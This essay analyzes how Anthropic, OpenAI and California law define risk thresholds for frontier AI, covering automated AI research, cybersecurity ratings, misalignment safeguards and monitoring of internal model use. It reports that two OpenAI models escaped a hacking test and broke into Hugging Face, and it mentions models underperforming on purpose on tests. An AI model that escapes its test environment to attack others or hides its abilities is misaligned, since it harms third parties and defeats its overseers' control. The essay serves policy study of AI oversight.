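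One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expected doublings is useful in a safety rule because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time a doubling appears in their results, the faster research has been under way for months.

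Here Anthropic read its threshold broadly. It could have waited for a released model to show the doubling, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. The consequences were manageable because the policy calls for better security, monitoring and reporting at this point rather than a halt. Anthropic also made the declaration in a document for investors, who can sue a company that misleads them about its risks. A safety framework alone does not usually create that pressure to be candid.

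The consequences of the declaration are less clear. Outside review becomes mandatory when a risk report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, but the November finding concerns the company's pace and models that did not yet exist. A narrow reader could argue that no current model is highly capable, so the review is still optional. But a separate part of the policy, Anthropic's plan for the threshold, includes risk reports "subject to external review". Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

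Four days before the declaration, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but was giving her own view and had not seen the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate as Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 falls inside that range. Although the threshold is a precise number, nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to tell clearly whether Anthropic has crossed it.

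The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from training models to reason at length, as OpenAI had a year earlier, and that AI coding assistants may have had little to do with it. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025.

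Even if nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible, it doesn't by itself put Anthropic below the threshold. Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and both explanations can be plausible. But nostalgebraist also points out that the best models across the industry did not speed up twice. The policy doesn't specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means the pace of Anthropic's models or everyone's. Anthropic's pace may have doubled since 2025 while the industry's changed much less.

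### OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI defines in two ways:

- **Leading indicator:** the model is a superhuman research scientist.
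- **Lagging indicator:** it causes a generational improvement in models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI cites the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. That implies a generation took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI's threshold requires a much larger speedup than Anthropic's. If normal progress were 9-fold a year, Anthropic's doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, while OpenAI's fivefold rate would mean 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold. Because the lagging indicator requires several months of evidence, a company that waited for it could gain more than a year's worth of normal progress before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. The leading indicator is meant to give an earlier warning, but it depends on the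 word "superhuman", which OpenAI does not define.

OpenAI compares new models with progress in 2024, which cannot change. This baseline is better than Anthropic's in that it doesn't require estimating what progress would be without AI. The weak point is the word "generational", because OpenAI chooses when to give a model a new name and does not specify how much better a model must be to count as a new generation.

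OpenAI determined in the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that the model did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. It later designated Astra as Critical, but for cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents have become much better at research since February, so the finding is a poor guide to its newer models.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

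These figures are most relevant to the High threshold. A good mid-career engineer would presumably finish more than half of such short tasks. But OpenAI's definition concerns *impact*, and an agent that often fails can still have a large impact if a researcher runs many copies of it. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Researchers may use AI freely because they don't pay for it themselves, but using this much suggests they find it valuable.

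The figures are much weaker evidence about the pace of research. If the agents could do 46 percent of all research work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 percent, so research could go at most about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). A fivefold speedup would require the agents to do 80 percent of the work instantly. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage. It could also be larger, because cheap agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. The figures also don't show whether a faster researcher produces a better model sooner.

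### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

On November 22 OpenAI also published a measure of its models themselves, their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

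In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated the trend for METR from OpenAI's data on 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. The data give each model's loss when predicting the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The researchers fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

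The loss figures can't establish that OpenAI has crossed its own Critical threshold, even though seven is more than five and the faster trend has lasted several months. They show that OpenAI's models have been improving much faster at predicting the company's code, but the threshold requires a *model* to have caused a new *generation* of models.

Loss also does not capture much of what makes a new generation better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems by trial and reward. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in the same article. Reinforcement learning contributed a great deal to the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generation, so a company that tracked only loss could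 have missed most of that step.

Human research alone may also explain the sudden drop in loss. The forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. gw does not claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up, so figures from 2027 could help to test it.

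Other measures don't show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note from December 5 about why OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while two indices of capability do not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. OpenAI's framework does not specify how to measure a generation. Progress in 2026 would look more than five times as fast as before if OpenAI chose loss, but the speedup would largely disappear if it chose either index.

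## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, read narrowly and read cautiously

In 2026 OpenAI twice had to apply the cybersecurity thresholds in its safety framework. In February it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without a safeguard that critics said the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and meant something narrower. In August it slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not show that Astra was below the highest threshold.

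### What High and Critical mean

The table gives the thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, with the open-ended qualifiers in italics. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against attack.

| Level | Threshold | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "*reasonably hardened* targets" or by automating the search for "*operationally relevant* vulnerabilities" and their use | Secure the model during development; add safeguards against misuse before public release; add safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside OpenAI |
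| Critical | Without human help, the model can build "functional zero-day exploits of *all severity levels*" for "*many hardened* real-world *critical* systems", or it can attack "*hardened* targets" with "*novel* strategies" when someone gives it only a broad goal | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Misalignment here means that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as opposed to a person misusing it.

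"Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. Almost every company network is hardened to some extent, and OpenAI does not explain how a "reasonably hardened" target differs from a "hardened" one. Read literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and missed the trivial ones. OpenAI presumably meant that the flaws a model finds must include the most severe kind.

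OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, though OpenAI's board can reverse it.

### What the 2025 rewrite took out

OpenAI wrote these definitions in April 2025, when it replaced the framework's first version, from December 2023. It also dropped persuasion, a model's ability to influence what people believe and do, as a tracked category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk. One is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria and said it would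 instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and investigate attempts to use them for propaganda.

This was a large narrowing, because no level of persuasive ability can now cross a threshold. OpenAI reasonably argued that persuasion needs different remedies, and it would be hard to identify the point at which a persuasive model endangers thousands of lives. But rules about political campaigning restrict OpenAI's customers without defining when a model is too persuasive for OpenAI to release.

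The rewrite also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This would change what OpenAI has to do when a model crosses a threshold, but not the threshold itself. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These are serious conditions, and the announcement would let outsiders object. But if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own a great deal and still meet the last condition.

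### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule this out. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's tests: hacking puzzles, break-ins to flawed web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. It solved 80 percent of the network scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

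OpenAI cautiously rated the model High, though it could have defended a lower rating. It regarded passing all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient, and an outside security firm, Irregular, had found that the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one of its test suites.

The dispute was about what the High rating required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

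The disputed clause calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and adds only that they are "for large-scale internal deployment". In the next column of the same table, OpenAI describes the risk that models could get around its technical controls, and adds the condition "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

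In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

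The table gives some support for OpenAI's reading. The clause is in a column for "risk-specific" safeguards, and the only risk in that row that clearly involves misalignment is the one that mentions autonomy. The reading also makes practical sense, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to sabotage its developer, even if it is very good at hacking.

The rest of the framework fits the Midas Project's reading better. In a second table, OpenAI asks for a misalignment safeguards report on any model that reaches High in any tracked category. OpenAI could answer that this entry applies only to autonomous models because it appears in the row on long-range autonomy. That answer fits poorly with an appendix listing the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. The first argument is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", with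 autonomy tests as the evidence. OpenAI would have little use for that argument if only autonomous models needed these safeguards.

So OpenAI could have made its point about GPT-5.3-Codex within the existing framework, by writing the report and arguing in it that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. Instead, it made autonomy a precondition and avoided having to write the report.

The evidence about autonomy was also weak. OpenAI disclosed that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. But it also thought the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. These findings don't prove that the model could run a whole attack by itself, but they make that possibility hard to rule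 out.

OpenAI had decided to apply the safeguards for hacking ability if it could not rule out High. But in the same system card, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of autonomy and proceeded as if the model lacked it. If OpenAI had treated doubt about autonomy the same way as doubt about hacking ability, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading of the clause.

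OpenAI could not easily have provided those safeguards in February. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but reviewed the model's actions only after they had been taken. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. Under the broader reading, it would have had to improve its monitoring or limit its own use of the model.

OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. In November 2025, it predicted in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". If it had clarified the clause then, nobody could have suspected it of adjusting the text to suit a finished model. Instead, it explained what it meant by the clause in the document released with the first model the clause applied to. To its credit, it published that explanation and the weaknesses in its evidence, and most of the case against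 its reading comes from its own documents.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a later event, a cyberattack by OpenAI's own models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

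### Astra and the "cannot rule out" default

That attack happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that they had on a plain reading of the text, but pointed out that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI might argue, for instance, that to reach Critical a model had to find flaws that give an attacker control of an entire operating system.

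That argument would address only half of the definition. A model can also reach Critical by attacking hardened targets with novel strategies, however severe the flaws it uses. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not "hardened" or that the strategy was not "novel". When Nolan asked whether the models met the threshold, the company replied that it was conducting a thorough review.

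Two weeks later, OpenAI was much more cautious about a different model. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI added that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but did not explain how the attack was consistent with that rating.

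A "cannot rule out" default reverses the effect of a vague word. Suppose reasonable people could interpret "many" hardened systems as anything from 5 to 20. The table shows how a company would rate three imaginary models under two defaults.

| Hardened systems the model can break into | Company must show that the model is Critical | Company must rule out Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Below Critical | Below Critical |
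| 10 | Below Critical | Treated as Critical |
| 30 | Critical | Critical |

The default matters only in the middle row, where the meaning of "many" is in dispute. If the company has to show that the model is Critical, it can use the strictest plausible meaning and say that ten systems are not enough. If it has to rule Critical out, it must also consider the loosest plausible meaning, and it can't be confident that ten is too few. The vaguer the word, the more models fall into the middle row, so under the first default vagueness helps a company that wants to avoid a safeguard, while under the second it makes the safeguard harder to avoid.

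OpenAI's framework does not require this default. Under it, OpenAI must assume the worst about test results only if a model may be underperforming on purpose. In other doubtful cases, OpenAI could stop erring on the side of safety without changing the framework.

The default also depends on the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ruled out Critical capability for biological weapons because Astra scored below the pass marks on four tests. OpenAI took sensible precautions, such as running some tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse. But it wrote that a pass mark was difficult to set for three of the four tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. With lower pass marks, OpenAI might not have been able to rule out Critical.

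Caution can also interrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI used deliberately difficult examples to test the system that screened GPT-5.3-Codex's conversations, only 37 percent of the user requests and 24 percent of the model responses it flagged were actually harmful or high-risk. Ordinary conversations are easier to judge, but such a system will still interrupt some security staff who are trying to fix the flaws they ask about.

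### The evidence for the Critical rating

On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Experts had tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in each it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. In another test, it broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one.

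A lawyer who wanted to keep Astra at High could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not clearly "many" systems, and that the software in the other test may not have been "critical". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges classed as Hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top class, Elite. The lawyer could have cited the failure on Elite challenges as proof that Astra could not find flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not make these arguments, and its plain-language explanation of the rating left out the phrase about severity levels.

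Outside evidence came three months later from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

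The result supports the Critical rating, but it bears mainly on the half of the definition about novel attacks on hardened targets, since a test on one network cannot show what a model would do to "many" systems. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do with the models. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that OpenAI had reason to rate it lower than Astra, even after the Hugging Face attack.

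### How much development OpenAI halted

The framework's instruction for a Critical model is to "halt further development", and OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on August 19 that these included the largest run of its kind that OpenAI had planned. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It released Astra on September 3.

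OpenAI can defend this using the framework's text. On August 7 it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, but it had not determined that it was. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards and controls, so OpenAI could lift it by writing a standard. But outsiders could not look up what a Critical standard was, because the published framework sets out security controls only for High models. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still rewriting it in August 2026.

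After OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its decision to release the model depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework sets no number for that. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI had further layers of protection and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The rating led to real safeguards and a delay of several weeks, though someone reading the words "halt further development" might have expected more.

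### Why the readings differed

OpenAI's decisions in February and August were more alike than they first appear. Both times, it read the thresholds broadly, rating the model cautiously under the same "cannot rule out" default. It then read the resulting obligation narrowly, which let most of its work continue.

The burden each decision placed on OpenAI explains much of this. By February OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards against misuse, so it was ready to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High. It lacked adequate safeguards against misalignment for internal use, but under its reading of the clause it didn't need them. Caution about Astra was more disruptive, because OpenAI held up training and delayed a major release. But it had already begun to pause training and tighten its controls after the Hugging Face attack, so the rating caused less additional disruption than it would have a few months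 earlier.

The evidence had also changed. The July attack lasted days, which made it difficult to claim that OpenAI's best models lacked long-range autonomy. In September the company wrote that its framework required internal safeguards for Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". It had kept its February reading, which required both conditions, and found that Astra met them. But better evidence does not explain OpenAI's decision in February, when it knew its tests for autonomy were poor and treated that weakness as a reason to proceed.

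OpenAI was probably motivated in part by publicity. On August 4, three days before the Astra statement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure. Later that month OpenAI called for a stronger version of the California safety law it had lobbied against in 2025. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this might also hinder competitors and improve OpenAI's standing with regulators and investors. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it. These motives could explain why OpenAI published its doubts within a day, but they explain the rating itself poorly, since the British tests later supported it.

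The default helped most where OpenAI applied it, but it did not cover long-range autonomy, the condition at issue in the February dispute. If OpenAI had also been required to rule out long-range autonomy before skipping the misalignment safeguards, both readings of the ambiguous clause would probably have led to the same result.

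## Pre-set tests and numerical triggers for AI

OpenAI rated Astra cautiously because of a default it could drop at any time. A developer can commit more firmly by choosing a test or a number before it has a model to judge. Anthropic did that in September 2023 but abandoned most of it thirteen months later. California has since put a number into law, but most models Anthropic released in 2026 probably fall below it.

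### Fixed tests in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy specified tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own. Anthropic was concerned about autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain the resources it needs and keep running without human help. A model that reached the specified level automatically needed stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the company also had to test its models every three months, use 1 percent of compute to draw out their full ability, and maintain a six-fold safety buffer.

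The buffer was meant to cover growth between tests. The tests had to show that both the current model and a model with six times its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would stay below the threshold. If a company retests each time effective compute grows fourfold, a model that passes with a six-fold buffer will still have some of it left at the next test, so in theory the company never crosses a threshold unexpectedly.

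In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses.

| Requirement | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test every three months | Finished its latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Use the specified autonomy tasks | Replaced them without amending the policy | Stopped specifying tests in advance |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Left out some basic techniques | Began tracking such gaps |
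| Show a six-fold buffer | Relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain | Asked for informal estimates instead |

Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. In one case testing ran three days late, and Anthropic used the extra time to improve the tests. It could report that delay only because its policy set a deadline. If the policy had told staff to test models "regularly", nobody could have said whether they were late.

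But the fixed criteria still left room for interpretation. Anthropic called its own definition of the three-month interval ambiguous, much as Congress left it unclear when the 60-day limit on military action starts to run. The autonomy tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic conceded that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment before anyone replaced them. The company thought its new tasks were a stronger test of the same standard, the ability to do work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and it may well have been right. Still, a company that can replace a test without amending its policy can also choose one that its model is likely to fail.

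Worse, nobody knew how to measure the buffer. Showing that a model six times larger would be safe requires an accurate forecast of how abilities grow with scale, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions. Two assessors in 2024 could have disagreed about "six-fold" as well as "sufficiently far", even though "six-fold" sounds much more exact.

### Replacing the tests with an argument

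Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance. Its revised policy of October 2024 replaced the set tests with an "affirmative case", a general argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic worried that fixed tests would miss new dangers or go out of date, and it also wanted to avoid asking its board to approve the tests in advance.

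Some of the other changes replaced a number with a judgment. Instead of using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities, staff had to match the effort they expected from an adversary. This is a better goal, because a government trying to build a weapon would not limit itself to 1 percent. It is also harder to check, because an auditor can calculate a percentage from computing records but has to guess how hard an adversary would try.

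Anthropic said it doubled the testing interval, a seemingly excessive response to a three-day delay, because the shorter schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A fourfold increase in effective compute would also trigger a full assessment, so the company could not wait six months while it trained a much larger model.

The threshold for autonomous replication became a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would now prompt more tests and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically require the stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had used these abilities as a trigger while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it no longer thought they required ASL-3 protections. That is a respectable reason to correct a threshold, but the change also narrowed the set of models that must have the stronger safeguards.

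An if-then commitment is useful to outsiders if they can tell when its condition has been met. Set tests required Anthropic to say in advance which results would count against a model, while a general argument allowed it to decide how much each result mattered after seeing them all. A company eager to release a model can weigh the results badly without lying, by giving the reassuring tests a little more weight than the worrying ones.

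The new approach improved on the tests in one respect, by putting the burden of proof on the company. Because of this, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, which might have passed a fixed test by a point or two. Giving up the tests was therefore reasonable while the burden of proof remained, but the decision looks worse now that Anthropic has dropped that burden, as it did in February 2026.

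Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models that needed the level below. This would have made the company write its tests before it had a finished model to protect. It dropped the promise in March 2025, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The current policy states that Anthropic cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

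Most of the numbers left in the policy concern procedure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it must analyze an unreleased model within 30 days of determining that it poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Outsiders can check the publication dates but can't see when the 30 days began. Anthropic also loosened one rule by introducing a procedural number. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance could read the full risk reports, but the policy now guarantees this only for "at least 200" employees. Anthropic made this change to protect very sensitive information as it grew, and the other staff still receive a version with minimal redactions.

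### Benchmarks that trigger nothing

Anthropic still sets numerical marks for some of its tests. The May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 defines "benchmarks of notable capability" for biology. The table shows how Opus 4.8 did on most of them.

| Test | Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Reached? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | No |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.89 | Yes |
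| Virology questions with images | Average score of human experts, 0.221 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Designing RNA sequences | Better than 75 percent of human participants | Below the benchmark | No |
| Predicting how RNA sequences behave | Better than 75 percent of human participants | Better than 90 percent | Yes |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will work | Better than a basic use of a specialized protein model | Above the benchmark | Yes |

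Opus 4.8 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions, and Anthropic added no new safeguard in response. It had good reason not to. The first three tests relate to CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. Anthropic already applies CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier, so the score could not trigger any further protections.

It also no longer separates one model from another. An expert average was a natural threshold when models scored below it, but Opus 4.7 scored 0.5 on the same questions and Mythos Preview scored 0.574, so all three models are far above 0.221. The newer Opus did slightly worse than the older one.

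The last three tests relate to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, where the benchmarks might have made a difference. Anthropic describes these tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a dangerous model would do well on them but a model could also do well without being dangerous. It decided that Opus 4.8 was below CB-2 mainly by comparing it with Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had already judged to be below the threshold, so it ran no sessions with human experts and no uplift trials on Opus 4.8. This saves work, but a mistake about Mythos Preview would carry over to every weaker model cleared the same way.

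Another test in the system card supports Anthropic's case against automatic triggers. It measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. An automated script graded Opus 4.8 as succeeding for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks the script wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It does not use the test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the result had been binding, Anthropic might have restricted Opus 4.8 and cleared Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview is the stronger model.

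A developer can also change how it scores a test. Anthropic found that two new measures for the RNA task, including the median quality of a model's designs, distinguished recent models better than the original measures did. It reported the new scores but kept its benchmarks on the original measures, which preserved the comparison with human participants. This is a sensible way to improve a test without changing the threshold during an assessment.

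### Warnings below the threshold

A developer can use a numerical threshold to trigger a mandatory closer look at a model, rather than to decide whether the model is dangerous. Google DeepMind does this with its alert thresholds, which are set below its Critical Capability Levels.

An early warning can be cruder than a test that decides whether a company may release a model, because its mistakes do less harm. If a flawed script sets off a false alarm as an early warning, the company wastes some of its experts' time. Using that script to decide on release could delay a harmless model for months, and staff would be tempted to explain the result away.

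The alert has to be far enough below the dangerous level to leave time for a response. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the company tests every six months, and scores rise by 10 points between tests. An alert at 70 would be just early enough. If the rise doubles to 20 points, a model could score 65 on one test, too low to set off the alert, and 85 on the next. The company would then have to lower the alert to 60 or test every three months.

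Anthropic's six-fold buffer had the same purpose but required forecasting what a larger model could do. With a fixed alert score, no one has to make that forecast on the day of the test, but whoever sets the score still has to estimate the pace of progress. After an alert, Google DeepMind still decides whether the model has reached the Critical Capability Level, and the definitions of those levels contain words such as "substantially".

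### How the law defines a catastrophe

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets numerical thresholds for the harm that developers must consider. A California Assembly committee analysis summarizes a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries. Other documents set very different thresholds.

| Document | Harm that counts |
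| --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's policy | For example, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

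An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would qualify under California law but would be far too small for either company's definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A voluntary policy can properly concentrate on the very worst outcomes, but a reader who knows the California definition could easily think that Anthropic's policy covers much more than it does. A lawyer checking whether the company has obeyed SB 53 would also need to read the compliance documents.

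The numbers in SB 53 also leave room for interpretation, because the law qualifies them with words of degree. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. All the harm must come from a single incident, so two attacks that each killed 40 people might not count unless investigators treated them as one. A company that wanted to dismiss a risk would probably argue about those words rather than the threshold of 50 people.

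Under SB 53, each company still chooses its own capability thresholds. The law does not set a level of danger at which a company must add safeguards. According to the California Assembly analysis, developers must describe how, if at all, they deal with catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no standard for what they describe. The numbers in the law mostly determine which companies have to publish their thresholds.

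New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Remaining differences include the deadline for reporting incidents. RAISE gives developers 72 hours, while the deadline under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI depends on the incident's severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

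Unlike SB 53, the Code asks the developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do. Developers still write their own tiers, but they would struggle to defend a phrase like "significantly help" as measurable without a test for it.

### What counts toward 10^26 operations

California identifies the models it regulates by the computing power used to train them. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces three definitions:

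- **Frontier model:** a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- **Frontier developer:** a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to train one.
- **Large frontier developer:** a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

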